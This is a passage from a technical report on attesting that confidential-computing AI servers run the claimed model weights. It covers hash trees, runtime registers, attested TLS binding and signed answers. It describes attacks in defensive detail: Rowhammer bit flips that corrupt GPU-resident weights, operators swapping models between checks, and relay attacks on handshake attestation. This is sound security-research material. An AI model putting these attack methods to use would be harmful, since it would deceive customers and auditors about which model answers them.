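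*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) describes a system of this kind, built on an Intel TDX machine with an H100. At startup, the system computes one SHA-256 hash over all the weights and signs it together with a nonce. This took 58 to 65 seconds for three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. If the weights were stored at two bytes per parameter, that is less than 0.3 gigabytes a second, and 140 gigabytes would take eight or nine minutes at the same rate. A single SHA-256 hash has to process the data in order, whereas the blocks of a Merkle tree can be hashed in parallel, so a production system would probably do better with a tree.

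The system reuses the stored hash for every later answer instead of hashing the weights again. It can also generate its own signing key inside the TEE, get one hardware quote for that key, and use the key to sign answers. This added 0.003% to 0.005% to the running time of one application, compared with 0.07% to 0.13% when getting a new hardware quote each time.

Their hash covers both the base model and an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes how the model behaves. In their experiments, the adapter was about 2% the size of the model. If the server hashed only the base model, the operator could replace the adapter without changing the evidence.

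The server also has to hash the copy of the weights that it will use. If it hashes the file on disk and then reads the file again to load it, the host can swap the file between the two reads. Duddu and He avoid this problem for their users' private inputs by hashing the copy in protected memory, and the same precaution works for weights. For data too large to fit in memory, they check each piece against the committed hash when the program reads it, as dm-verity does. *PAL\*M* (2026), a related system for TDX and the H100, handles large datasets on untrusted disks with a multiset hash, whose value doesn't depend on the order of the items. The system can therefore read a dataset in random order and still account for all of it.

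The data field has two drawbacks compared with a runtime register. The first is that it holds only 64 bytes and usually has to include a nonce or a key as well. Software can get around this by putting the hash of a longer list in the field and sending the list alongside the quote, as Imamura's prototype does with its audit results. The more serious drawback is that any program in the CVM with permission to request a quote can put any value in the field, including the hash of a model that isn't there, so the verifier has to trust all such programs. A dishonest program could add a false hash to a register too, but it couldn't erase the true one, so the verifier would find both in the log. According to the Linux kernel documentation, programs can use the registers directly from version 6.16 by reading and writing special files.

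### Integrity logs

Linux can also record file hashes itself, without help from the inference server. Its Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) hashes files as programs open them and writes each file's path and hash to a log. It extends a register with every entry, so nobody can rewrite the log undetected. IMA was designed around physical TPM chips. Intel's *Runtime Integrity Measurement and Attestation in a Trust Domain* describes the kernel changes that let IMA use RTMR2 on a TDX machine instead.

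The verifier replays the log to check it against the signed register, finds the entries for the weights files and compares their hashes with the reference values. It has to trust the kernel and the IMA policy, which determines which files IMA hashes. Many policies mainly cover programs and libraries. If the policy skips large data files, the log will still be valid but will have no entry for the weights.

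The log covers much more than the model, so a verifier can also use it to reject a library with a known flaw. But this makes the log tedious to check, because the verifier needs a rule for every entry that could affect the result. An unfamiliar program might be harmless, or it might have supplied the server with other weights. Since IMA in this role records files without blocking them, a verifier who checked the log before the weights loaded would have to check it again afterwards.

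### Container policies

Many operators package their software in containers, which bundle a program with the files it needs. Confidential Containers, an open-source project, runs them inside a CVM under a policy that lists the permitted container images by hash. According to Imamura, the host gets the policy's hash into the evidence by putting it in the configuration field (HOST_DATA or MRCONFIGID) at launch. The host also passes the policy itself to the policy engine, a program inside the CVM. The engine hashes the policy, confirms that the hash matches the field, and starts only the containers that the policy allows.

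A verifier first checks the launch measurement to confirm that the expected policy engine is running. It then compares the configuration field with a hash of the expected policy. Finally, it compares the container hashes in the policy with the verifier's own reference values.

This covers the weights only if they are inside a container image. Images of several hundred gigabytes are awkward to distribute, so an operator will more likely keep the weights on a separate disk. The permitted container then has to check them, for instance against a root hash in its own files. The verifier has to trust the policy engine and that container, along with the firmware and kernel beneath them. In return, the operator can change the model by changing the policy, without changing the launch measurement.

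### A complete check, from certificate to weights

Tinfoil's customer guide, *Model weights*, includes a sample configuration entry for Gemma 4 31B, Google's open-weight model. The entry contains the exact Hugging Face revision, a root hash beginning `0900ca6b` and a data size of 62,578,683,904 bytes, or 15,277,999 blocks. Suppose a service on an AMD machine uses this entry, and a customer wants to check everything themselves.

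1. **Certificates.** The chain has to lead from the chip's key to AMD's root key, with no revoked certificate. If it doesn't, the quote may not come from a genuine AMD chip, and nothing else in it counts.
2. **Signature.** The chip's key has to verify the signature on the quote. If it fails, someone has altered or invented the contents.
3. **Data field.** It should contain the customer's nonce, or the public key of the connection the customer is using. If it contains neither, the quote may be old or may belong to another machine.
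4. **Guest policy and versions.** The quote states whether the CVM allows debugging and which versions of firmware and microcode the platform has. With debugging on, the host may be able to read and change the CVM's memory. An old version may have a flaw that lets an attacker do the same.
5. **Launch measurement.** The customer calculates it from the published firmware, kernel, initrd and command line, and the number of CPUs. A mismatch means that the machine started with different software or settings. It can be as harmless as a different CPU count, but the customer can't tell from the hash.
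6. **Startup code.** The customer, or an auditor, reads the source to confirm that it turns on dm-verity without weakening options and refuses to start with an unattested GPU. If it omits the GPU check, the weights may go to a GPU that the host can tamper with.
7. **Configuration file.** Its SHA-256 hash has to equal the one on the command line. If not, the operator has shown the customer a different file from the one in use.
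8. **Contents of the file.** The root hash should begin with `0900ca6b`, the server's command should point to the disk with that hash, and the container should be one whose code the customer trusts. If the command points somewhere else, the server may be running another model while the correct weights sit unused.
9. **Root hash.** The customer runs Modelwrap on the listed revision and compares the results. A mismatch suggests that the disk contains something other than the published files, though a difference in packaging can also cause it.

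Few customers will do all this for each connection, so Tinfoil's client software checks the signatures and compares the CVM's measurements with expected values from a public log. GitHub's servers build the software and publish those values, and nobody can later remove them from the log without leaving evidence. Tinfoil acknowledges that the log proves which program GitHub built but not that the program matches the published source code. To establish that, an auditor has to rebuild the program from the source and get the same bytes.

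*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), which presents a design for attested AI routers, includes the client's own checking software in the trusted computing base. If that software skips a comparison, the customer sees the check pass whatever the server is running.

### Public weights and private weights

If the weights are public, the last step in the list doesn't require trusting the operator, because anyone can download the revision and compute the root hash. At the speeds Tinfoil measured, packaging Gemma would take about a minute and a half after the download.

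Both sides have to hash the weights in the same way. Modelwrap's root hash covers a filesystem image, so it differs from a plain SHA-256 hash of the same weights file. Tinfoil numbers its packaging formats and pins the versions of its tools so that others can reproduce the image byte for byte. Matching root hashes are strong evidence that the weights are identical, but identical weights published under two names have different root hashes because the salt depends on the model's name and revision.

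Operators often serve a quantized copy of a public model, and its hash won't match the original's. The simplest remedy is to publish the quantized files too. *Attestable Audits* describes another method, which also works for secret weights. A measured program inside a TEE receives the full model, quantizes it, hashes both versions and obtains a signed statement containing the two hashes. Someone who trusts the hash of the full model can then recognise the quantized copy without seeing either file.

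If the weights are private, outsiders can't compute the root hash, so the hash alone shows them only whether the model has changed. A developer could register the hash of a weak model on the first day and serve that model for a year, and the hash would match the whole time.

The developer can also keep the weights secret from the company that runs the machines. Modelwrap can encrypt the disk, and the developer releases the key only to a CVM that has passed attestation. The root hash remains public but reveals practically nothing about the weights, because nobody could guess billions of parameters and test the guess. If an operator sells an unmodified open-weight model as its own, anyone who suspects this can package the public model with the same settings and compare the root hashes.

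### Why a signature on the file is weaker

Many developers already sign their model files. In 2025, Google released a stable version of a signing tool with NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer. Google recommends checking the signature when someone uploads a model to a repository, selects it for an application or uses it in another training run. A valid signature means the files haven't changed since the holder of a particular key signed them. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026) treats such a signature as an identity's claim about a model's hash, and leaves the recipient to decide whose claims to accept.

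Checking the signature on the model files protects a company from downloading a tampered model, but it does much less against an operator who controls the disk. Suppose a server reads all 140 gigabytes, verifies the signature, and then reads the files again to load them into the GPU. Between the two reads, the operator can replace some of the blocks, and the server will load weights that nobody signed. With dm-verity, the kernel checks the blocks during the second read too, and the replaced ones cause an error.

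dm-verity loses this advantage if someone turns on its `check_at_most_once` option, which saves time by checking each block only on the first read. The kernel documentation warns that it then detects only changes made while the system was offline. An operator who wanted to cheat could serve the right block once and a different one afterwards, so a verifier should treat the option as a failed check.

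A signature is also less specific than a hash. A developer may sign twenty models with one key, and a server that checks only for a valid signature would accept any of them, including last year's version. A remote customer also can't tell from the signature whether the server checked it, so the checking code has to be part of what the CVM measures.

The two methods can be combined, since the Linux kernel can require a valid signature on the root hash before it opens a dm-verity disk. The signature then identifies who approved the weights, and the hash tree ensures that the server reads only those weights. But if the measurements include only the public key and not the root hash, the customer learns who approved the model but not which model it is.

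## Can the model change after it has been measured?

A model can change in several ways after it has been measured. Attestation evidence describes a machine at one moment, but the machine answers prompts later. Security researchers call this interval the time-of-check to time-of-use gap. An operator can exploit such a gap by swapping a signed model file after the signature check but before the file is loaded.

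In attestation, the gap between measurement and use can last for weeks, because even a quote with a fresh nonce contains the launch measurement taken when the server's CVM started. Tinfoil describes this as a problem of launch state versus runtime state.

Here is one morning on such a server:

| Time | Event | What could go wrong afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | The CVM starts, and the processor fixes the launch measurement | Software in the CVM loads other weights or an adapter |
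| 9:02 | Startup code checks the GPU's attestation report | The host resets the GPU or attaches a different one |
| 9:05 | The server copies the weights into GPU memory | Something alters the weights, or the GPU code that uses them |
| 12:00 | The CVM returns a quote with the verifier's nonce | A manufacturer revokes a certificate, or the operator reuses the quote |
| 12:05 | The server answers a customer's prompt | |

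### Software that can load something else

After the launch measurement, dm-verity continues to restrict what the server can read from the weights disk, but it doesn't restrict anything else. A program in the CVM could fetch other weights over the network, and some serving software has commands for loading an adapter or updating a model without a restart. If the operator can reach such a command, the model can change after launch and the launch measurement in every later quote will still match.

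An operator who can log in to the CVM can replace the server program itself, so they don't need a special command. The image should therefore have no remote login, console or debugging tools, and a verifier can confirm this from the image's source code and settings. This takes little work and removes the easiest attack, but a bug in the server could give an attacker the same control as a login. Exploiting it wouldn't change the launch measurement either, because the verifier already expects the program that contains the bug.

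The measured code can also be built to prevent the server from loading new weights. The operator removes the commands for adapters and updates, blocks downloads, and lets the server read weights only from the verified disk. Each new version of the model then needs a restart and a new reference value. This adds little extra work for an open-weight model that rarely changes, but it is unsuitable for a service that loads a separate adapter for each customer.

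Such a service can record the changes instead. Before using an adapter, the measured code adds the adapter's hash to a runtime register, which software can extend but can't rewind. The register therefore covers the time between checks. If the server loads an adapter at 12:03 and unloads it at 12:06, a verifier who asks for a quote at 12:10 will still find the adapter in the log.

An attacker who has taken over the code that writes the log can load an adapter without recording it. Even if that code has not been compromised, the log may not show which requests used the adapter. The verifier also reads the log only after the customer has received an answer.

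### A GPU that resets or disappears

A GPU reset is fairly safe for the weights, because the measured software has to load them again through dm-verity. Resets can happen without an attack, because the driver normally shuts down when no program is using the GPU, and a new session then requires a reset. NVIDIA recommends persistence mode, which keeps the driver running.

If the software checks the GPU only at startup, the host could later attach another GPU, perhaps one with confidential mode turned off, whose memory the host can write to. The host can't do this unnoticed during a session, because the new GPU doesn't have the session keys and the server's commands would fail. After that failure, the measured code must either attest the new GPU before sending it any weights, or stop.

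A repeated check can also fail for an innocent reason. NVIDIA warns in an advisory that an H100-generation GPU running any of five versions of the 550-series driver might fail attestation after repairing a channel of its own memory. It recommends upgrading to version 550.127.05 or later. Until the operator upgrades, a cautious verifier should reject a GPU that fails, because an operator with a compromised GPU could offer the same excuse.

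### Changing weights that are already in GPU memory

Neither dm-verity nor the GPU's attestation report would reveal a change to weights that are already in GPU memory. Software in the CVM can overwrite them with an ordinary copy command, and someone without permission to change them can do so by exploiting a physical weakness of memory chips.

These chips store each bit as electric charge in a tiny cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. If a program accesses one row many thousands of times in quick succession, charge leaks from cells in nearby rows and some of their bits flip. This lets the program change data it has no permission to access. Researchers have known about this effect, called Rowhammer, in ordinary computer memory for more than a decade.

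Lin, Qu and Saileshwar first demonstrated it on NVIDIA GPUs in *GPUHammer* (2025). With error correction off, they tested four memory banks on each of three GPUs, for 30 hours per bank. They found eight bit flips on an RTX A6000, a workstation card with GDDR6 memory, and none on a laptop RTX 3080 or an A100, a data-centre GPU.

The researchers then used bit flips in the A6000's memory to damage five image-classification models whose weights were 16-bit numbers. In this format, changing the top bit of the exponent from 0 to 1 multiplies a weight by 65,536. One such flip cut ResNet50's accuracy from 80% to less than 0.1%. Flips in less important bits made almost no difference. These are the worst results from 50 attempts per model. The flips landed on randomly chosen weights, so the attack could break a model but couldn't replace it with one of the attacker's choosing.

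In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) gained much more control over the same type of card, again with error correction off. They aimed the bit flips at the GPU's page tables, which translate the addresses a program uses into memory locations. A wrong bit there can let an ordinary program read and write all of the GPU's memory, including another program's weights.

Lin and colleagues used this access to alter one branch instruction in cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for matrix arithmetic. The accuracy of five image models fell from between 57% and 80% to about 0.1%, while their running time changed by less than 7%. The weights were unchanged, so a fresh hash of them would have matched the reference value. Lin and colleagues also took control of the host computer through flaws in NVIDIA's driver. In a confidential system the driver runs inside the CVM, so a similar attack there might reach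 the software that produces the evidence, though nobody has demonstrated one.

NVIDIA's recommended defence was error-correcting code (ECC), which on these cards repairs one flipped bit in each 16 bytes and detects two. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) overwhelmed it by causing many more flips. With ECC off, they found about 114,000 flips per gigabyte on an A6000, compared with 16 in the first attack. With ECC on, they caused 94 errors that it detected but couldn't repair, and one triple flip that it repaired wrongly without reporting an error.

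Attackers could use both kinds of error to take over the host computer. Detected errors still worked because programs on the GPU kept running for about 10 milliseconds after detection, which is itself a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. That version of the attack also required the host's IOMMU, which restricts the memory that devices can reach, to be off. According to the research-computing group OSG (2026), NVIDIA responded in August 2026 by recommending that users combine ECC with the IOMMU and monitoring for memory errors, and use data-centre products where security matters more.

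### Are data-centre GPUs in confidential mode affected?

Nobody has demonstrated Rowhammer on a data-centre GPU in confidential mode. All the successful attacks described here used workstation cards with GDDR6. The H100 and its data-centre successors use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is built differently. GPUThor found no bit flips on the one HBM card it tested, an A30, and it tested no card from the H100's generation. According to The Next Web, NVIDIA says the same attack patterns caused no flips on cards with HBM2e, the A100's type of memory.

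This is weak evidence of safety, because the memory chips in an H100 have their own error correction, which may hide single flips from a researcher without preventing them. *GPUHammer* warns that error correction makes attacks harder but not impossible, since several flips close together can still defeat it. The GPUBreach paper lists its attack's effect in confidential mode as "Unknown". It also notes that an NVIDIA security notice lists the H100's generation and Blackwell as generations that Rowhammer may affect.

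Confidential mode removes the usual opportunity for a Rowhammer attack, which requires running code on the victim's GPU. In this mode the whole GPU belongs to one CVM, and NVIDIA doesn't support either of its main GPU-sharing features. An operator who can run any GPU code inside the CVM doesn't need Rowhammer, because they can overwrite the weights directly. A customer who only sends prompts has little control over how the GPU accesses its memory. Rowhammer is therefore mainly a concern when a service lets customers run their own GPU code beside the model.

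### Revoked certificates and old quotes

Firmware is harder to change during a session than weights are. An operator should have to reset the GPU to return to a flawed firmware version, and the next attestation report will then contain different measurements. A verifier who relies on the earlier report won't see the change.

Evidence can lose its value even when the machine stays the same. If NVIDIA revokes a certificate at 12:02, a verifier who checked at noon won't find out until the next check. The manufacturer may also know about a flaw long before its customers do. The GPUThor team told NVIDIA about their attack on April 29, 2026, and NVIDIA asked them not to publish until August 25. The cards they attacked predate NVIDIA's confidential mode, but a flaw in an attested GPU could stay secret for just as long, and every check would succeed in the meantime.

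A nonce protects against old quotes, but only for the verifier who chose it. Many customers will instead accept a stored quote that contains the public key of their connection. This is reasonable if the CVM creates the matching private key at startup and keeps it only in memory. A restart would then destroy the key, so an old quote still identifies the current run of the CVM. But the quote doesn't include anything that software has added to the registers since it was made, so a customer who wants to check for newly loaded adapters needs a fresh quote.

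### Checking again

Repeated attestation is only a partial remedy. Each round shows what software has added to the registers and lets the verifier check for revoked certificates and changed GPU firmware. But the launch measurement stays the same, even if an attacker has taken over the server since launch.

Checks are more effective at unpredictable times, because an operator who knows that they come on the hour can run a cheaper model in between. Suppose the operator runs the wrong model 10% of the time and any check during that time would detect it. One random check then has a 10% chance of catching the operator, and 20 independent random checks have an 88% chance of doing so at least once.

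The measured code can detect altered weights by hashing them again in GPU memory. Copying the 62.6 gigabytes of Gemma 4 31B weights back to the CVM would take about 16 seconds at 4 gigabytes a second, the speed Nertney gave for encrypted transfers. Hashing them at 0.3 gigabytes a second, roughly the speed of Duddu and He's system, would take another three and a half minutes. A hash tree would be faster, and the GPU could also do the hashing.

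Serving software often rearranges weights as it loads them, so the copy in GPU memory may not match the disk's root hash. The measured code would have to record a second reference value immediately after loading. It must also hash the copy the model is using, because an attacker who controls the server could keep a clean copy just for the checks. GPUBreach showed that an attacker can ruin a model's answers without touching its weights, so the check should include the GPU's program code.

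Checking a random sample of the layers takes less computation than checking all of them. *AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) does this for models on phones and similar devices, to stop resellers from replacing the manufacturer's model. The manufacturer embeds a watermark in each layer, which is a hidden pattern in the layer's outputs for certain secret inputs. After every 100 tokens of generated text, software in the device's TEE picks a few layers at random, copies them into the TEE and checks each for its watermark. If a watermark is missing, the device stops the model. On average, the checks slowed text generation by about 8% to 9%.

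If an attacker alters *t* of a model's *n* layers, and each round samples *k* of them, the chance of escaping detection for *r* rounds is

(C(*n* − *t*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*))^*r*

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* layers from *n*. With 36 layers, 4 of them altered and 4 sampled, the chance is 61% for one round and 0.7% for ten. An attacker who alters only one layer has an 89% chance of escaping one round and a 31% chance of escaping ten. Sampling is therefore much better at catching a replaced model than a small edit, and one altered bit can be enough to ruin a model.

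Zhang and colleagues tested this on an Arm processor with 16 gigabytes of memory, not on a data-centre GPU. Their design also assumes the device's operating system is trustworthy, and relies on its hypervisor to make sure that the layers being checked belong to the running model. A cloud customer can't trust the host's hypervisor, so measured code inside the CVM would have to do that job. This code could also compare hashes instead of watermarks, because a hash reveals any change to a sampled layer, whereas a watermark may survive a small one.

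### Attestation every ten minutes

Suppose that at 12:00 and again at 12:10 a verifier attests the server from the timeline, and that a customer receives an answer at 12:05. Both quotes are valid, contain fresh nonces and match the reference values. The image allows no administrator access, reads the base model only through dm-verity and records every adapter in a register, but it doesn't hash the weights again after loading them.

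At 12:05, a verifier with a quote from noon knows that a genuine processor started the expected software and that this software had recorded no unexpected adapter by noon. If the quote also contained the key for the customer's connection, and that key exists only in this CVM's memory, then the CVM hasn't restarted since noon. An operator might still relay the connection to another machine, depending on how the software uses the key. The verifier has to trust that the software kept working as intended between noon and 12:05.

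The 12:10 quote fills in some of what happened in between:

| Event at 12:03 | Does the 12:10 check reveal it? |
|---|---|
| The server loads an extra adapter | Yes, from the register and its log |
| NVIDIA revokes the GPU's certificate | Yes, if the verifier asks for its current status |
| The operator restarts the machine with another model, then restores the original | Only if both quotes should contain the same startup key |
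| An intruder exploits a bug and alters weights in GPU memory | No |

The restart is easy to miss because it resets the registers to zero, and the same startup sequence then returns them to the same values. Without the startup key, the two quotes can therefore match even though the server ran a different model at 12:05.

Checking every minute would reveal an adapter or a revoked certificate sooner and leave the operator less time for a restart. It wouldn't expose the intruder, because the new quotes don't depend on the weights now in GPU memory.

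## Is the machine that was attested the one that answers?

A valid quote shows that a genuine machine somewhere is running the expected software, but the customer's encrypted connection may end at a different machine. Suppose an operator runs the advertised model on one CVM and a cheaper model on fifty ordinary servers. A customer connects to one of the ordinary servers and sends a nonce. That server passes the nonce to the CVM, gets a fresh quote and forwards it to the customer. The signature, nonce, launch measurement and root hash are all correct, but the cheaper model answers the prompt.

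The service's ordinary web certificate shows that the server has the private key for the operator's domain name. The operator can install that key on all fifty-one machines, so the certificate doesn't show which one is answering.

### A key that only the CVM has

The remedy uses the way encrypted web connections start. They use a protocol called TLS, whose current version begins with a handshake:

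1. The client sends a random nonce and a public value for a Diffie-Hellman exchange.
2. The server replies with its own public value. Both sides encrypt the rest of the handshake with the secret they now share.
3. The server sends its certificate and signs a hash of the messages so far with the matching private key.
4. Each side sends a "Finished" message. Both then switch to new keys, which encrypt the prompts and answers.

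To tie the connection to the CVM, the measured software generates a key pair inside it, puts a hash of the public key in the quote's data field, and signs the handshake in step 3 with the private key. The client checks that the hash in the quote matches the public key that verifies the signature. The ordinary server can still forward the quote, but it can't produce the signature. If it passes the encrypted traffic on to the CVM, the CVM is the machine that answers.

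This works only if nobody else has the private key. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) point out in *Early Attestation Considered Very Harmful* that a valid quote doesn't show how the software got the key or who has a copy. If the operator's deployment tool delivers the key to the CVM at startup, the operator can keep a copy and use it on any server. The verifier therefore has to confirm from the source code that the software generates the key itself and never exports it. Generating the key securely also requires good random numbers. Sardar and colleagues cite a flaw in AMD's Zen 5 processors, which could return insufficiently random values while reporting success, though nobody has shown that it broke an attested connection.

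### Diversion and relay

Attested TLS protocols combine TLS with attestation. Intel's version, RA-TLS, creates the evidence before the handshake and sends it in place of the usual certificate. In a proposed internet standard, the server produces the evidence during the handshake so that the evidence can include a fresh value from the client.

*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) analysed both and found diversion attacks. Because the evidence replaces the certificate, the client can verify what kind of machine it has reached but not whose it is. According to the IETF's *RATS Security Considerations* (2026), an attacker who controls the network and has the attestation key of any one machine in the world can redirect the connection to that machine.

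Diversion to another machine matters less for the model's identity than for secrecy, because if the other machine is intact and has the same measurements, it runs the same weights. *TEE Anchor* (2026) argues that diversion is a threat only when it leads to a machine that someone can attack physically. Also checking an ordinary certificate would help against an outsider, but not against the operator, who owns the domain.

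In a relay attack, the attacker takes evidence that a genuine machine produced for one connection and presents it on another. The operator with fifty-one machines did this with a nonce. It is harder to tell whether including more than a nonce in the quote prevents such an attack.

### Seven candidates and a theorem prover

Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, tested seven values that a server could put in the data field during the handshake. They used ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks by someone who can read, block and alter all the network traffic. In their model, the attacker could also obtain the server's short-lived private key, whose matching public key goes in the quote.

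The property they tested is simple. Suppose a client accepts evidence *e* on a connection with key *x*, and a server produced *e* on a connection with key *y*. If the evidence belongs to one connection only, then *x* = *y*. They tested this for three keys, each of which depends on more of the handshake than the one before:

- Level 1: the shared Diffie-Hellman secret
- Level 2: the key that encrypts the client's last handshake message
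- Level 3: the key that encrypts the client's application data, including prompts

| Value in the data field | Level reached | Known users |
|---|---|---|
| Client's TLS nonce | None | Meta, in an earlier design |
| Separate nonce for attestation | None | |
| Early exporter | 1 | |
| Server's public key | None | |
| Attestation nonce and early exporter | 1 | |
| Attestation nonce and server's public key | None | Meta's updated design, Edgeless Contrast, Cocos AI up to 0.8.2 |
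| Attestation nonce, server's public key and early exporter | 1 | An earlier draft of the proposed standard |

The early exporter is a value that both sides derive from the client's first message. Sardar and colleagues also designed their own binding, which reached level 2. None of the bindings reached level 3, because the key for application data depends on the handshake up to the server's Finished message, and the server has to send its evidence before that message.

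All seven are insecure in the models, but some attacks are much harder than others. If the quote contains only a nonce, the attacker forwards the client's nonce to a genuine machine. If it also contains the server's public key, the attacker has to steal the matching private key. They connect to the genuine server, pass on the client's nonce, collect the evidence, and use the stolen key to sign the handshake with the client.

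How much this matters depends on how easily someone could steal that key. *TEE Anchor* argues that, under its assumptions, stealing it would take a physical attack. Sardar and colleagues also allow for software bugs and for keys that the CVM receives from outside. Their broader assumption seems safer for an AI service, because its serving software is large and changes often. A bug that lets an attacker read a little of the CVM's memory would be enough to steal the key, even if it didn't let them change the model. The attacker could then impersonate the CVM from any server until the CVM changed its key.

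### Which products were affected

The public catalogue of software vulnerabilities lists this flaw as CVE-2026-33697, with a severity of 7.5 out of 10. It affects Cocos AI, a platform that lets several parties compute on their private data inside CVMs. According to OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026), versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 are vulnerable on both AMD and Intel hardware if an attacker can extract the short-lived TLS key. The entry listed no known exploitation when it was published in March 2026.

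The same weakness appeared in other products, and their status has changed since the first reports. The draft that Sardar and colleagues published on November 26, 2026 gives this picture:

| Product | Status |
|---|---|
| Cocos AI | Attests after the handshake since version 0.9.0 |
| Two TLS libraries from Privasys | Archived; Privasys now attests after the handshake |
| Reference code from an industry group, the Confidential Computing Consortium | Archived in July |
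| Edgeless Contrast, which runs containers in CVMs | Still attests during the handshake; version 1.16.0 added an optional workaround |
| Meta's Private Processing, which runs AI features for WhatsApp | Still attests during the handshake |

Sardar and colleagues consider Contrast and Private Processing still vulnerable. Contrast's workaround relies on a list of hardware identifiers, and they object that users have to trust Edgeless for it. Meta's change to Private Processing is an improvement even under Sardar and colleagues' models, because an attacker now needs a stolen key and not just a forwarded nonce.

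The draft also lists 20 published CVEs against this kind of attestation, several with severities above 9. The total is a poor measure of the handshake problem because it also covers the software around attestation. The highest-rated entry, at 9.6, concerns policies in Contrast that failed to detect some substituted container images. The draft's September version, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues' *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (2026), includes an advisory for Cocos AI, whose client could accept AMD evidence with an empty data field. This is an ordinary programming error, but it is arguably worse than the handshake problem, since a quote with no key in it can be used on any connection.

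Responding to some news coverage that suggested the whole technology was broken, Van Lare (2026) argues in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* that the flaw lies in how these protocols bind evidence to a connection, not in the hardware root of trust. That is correct, because the processors still isolated the CVMs and signed true statements about them, as the formal analysis assumed they would. But a remote customer sees only the connection, so one who accepted relayed evidence would be just as wrong about the model as if the hardware had failed.

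### Attesting after the handshake

Sardar and colleagues recommend finishing the handshake before attestation. The client then sends a nonce over the encrypted connection. The CVM derives a value from that connection's secrets, puts it in the quote with the nonce, and sends the quote back. The client derives the same value and compares it with the one in the quote. An attacker in the middle has separate connections to the client and the genuine CVM, with different secrets, so the CVM's quote contains the wrong value for the client even if the attacker has stolen the signing key.

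This adds one round trip between client and server, but it lets the client ask for a new quote at any time without reconnecting. The client needs new quotes anyway to learn about adapters loaded since the last one. Sardar and colleagues believe this method reaches level 3. Others in the IETF still support a competing draft that keeps evidence in the handshake and makes a later check optional.

Van Lare, whose employer Anjuna sells confidential-computing software, prefers to attest before any connection exists. A machine that passes receives a secret, which both ends use to set up the private connection. This suits a company that wants to connect its own CVMs. It is less suitable for checking an operator, because whoever hands out the secret also has it, and if that is the operator, it could give the secret to an ordinary server too.

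*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) presents TLSLatch, which requires no changes to the server program. Software in the CVM monitors the handshake and puts a hash of the server's Diffie-Hellman public value in the evidence. The server chooses a new value for each connection, so someone who has stolen only the signing key can't use the evidence. TLSLatch attests a value only if it belongs to an active TLS connection on the same machine. Without that rule, a server outside could send its own value to the CVM and get evidence for it. The other designs need the same precaution, so the encrypted connection has to end inside the CVM, not at a proxy in front of it.

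### Joining the CPU's evidence to the GPU's

The connection now ends in the right CVM, but the weights are in a GPU that signs its own report. A client could collect reports from both the CVM and the GPU and check each with the manufacturer of the chip that signed it. Using one nonce for both would show that the reports are fresh, but not that the two chips are in the same server, because the operator could forward the nonce to a GPU in another building.

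The measured software has to link the GPU's report to the CPU's quote. It can get the report from the GPU it is using, hash it together with the client's nonce and the connection key, and put the result in the quote. It can also check the GPU itself and refuse to start if the check fails, as Tinfoil's startup code does. In both cases the client relies on the CPU's quote as evidence of which software examined the GPU. An attacker who can forge that quote can pair it with a report from a GPU elsewhere, as TEE.fail demonstrated.

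For *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), the security company CENSUS tested whether attestation worked consistently across Intel CPUs and H100 GPUs on early-access Google Cloud machines that combined the two. Its researchers checked the CPU through Intel's service and the GPU through NVIDIA's. The basic procedures worked as expected, but the researchers concluded that the surrounding tools needed improvement before they could support "consistent, verifiable trust guarantees" at scale. Their reasons included firmware that outsiders can't verify independently and the concentration of trust in the manufacturers.

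They also tried to reproduce the CPU's measurements. They built a boot image that bundled the kernel, initrd and command line, and the value they calculated for RTMR1 matched the one in the quote. They didn't calculate RTMR0, which varies more. They could reproduce MRTD with a Google tool, although part of the firmware's source is closed. They found that the GPU's attestation report doesn't show whether the GPU is in the ready state.

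CENSUS tested a preview in April 2025, so its complaints about tools may be out of date. The format that Kostal and colleagues proposed in 2026 would give the client one combined result. But a warning in the study applies to any hosted checking service. A client that gets a signed token from Intel still has to compare the nonce and the other data fields itself. Intel's service takes no part in the client's connection, so it cannot check whether the key in the quote belongs to that connection.

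### A signature on each answer

An attested connection adds little overhead, because one quote can cover every prompt and answer that passes through it, and the CVM can reuse a stored quote for other customers. But the customer can't later prove to someone else that an answer came from the CVM. Both ends of a TLS connection have the same encryption keys, so the customer could have written the answer themselves. The evidence also covers only the connection to the CVM, so a reseller with an attested connection may still send its customers an answer from another model.

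A signature on each response solves both problems. In the design by Duddu and He, software in the TEE produces

signature = Sign(Hash(system prompt, input evidence, model evidence, output), nonce)

The input evidence is a signed hash of the input, and the model evidence is a signed hash of the weights. A customer can recompute the hashes of their prompt and the answer, and compare the weight hash with a reference value. If the system prompt is secret, its owner can publish its hash in advance. A reseller can forward the signed answer but can't change it without invalidating the signature. An auditor can check the signed answer a year later.

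Signing answers with a key that the hardware has attested once adds negligible overhead, as in Duddu and He's tests. They also describe batching, in which the software arranges many answers in a Merkle tree and gets one quote for the root. With 1,024 answers in a batch, each customer needs ten extra hashes, or 320 bytes, to check their own. But nobody can check an answer until the batch is complete. Even without batching, a customer who reads an answer as the model writes it sees most of the text before the signature arrives.

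The weight hash is computed at startup, so the signature would still verify if someone had since altered the weights in GPU memory. The operator could also request several signed answers to the same prompt and deliver the one it likes best, unless the software accepts each nonce only once. Anyone who stole the signing key could sign any answer, much as a stolen TLS key defeats attestation during the handshake. Signed answers outlast the connection, so the verifier also needs to know when the key was in use.

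Signatures don't keep prompts private either. The reseller can read everything it forwards unless the customer also encrypts the prompt to a key held in the CVM. A customer who wants secrecy therefore needs an attested connection, and a customer who may later have to prove what a model wrote needs signed answers. A regulator would find signed answers more useful, but they cover only requests that reached an attested machine, and the operator may have other machines that don't sign their answers.

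## How much has to be taken on trust from chip makers and their firmware?

A valid certificate chain shows that NVIDIA, AMD or Intel vouched for a key, but the verifier has to take the company's word for nearly everything behind it.

| What the verifier accepts | If it's wrong |
|---|---|
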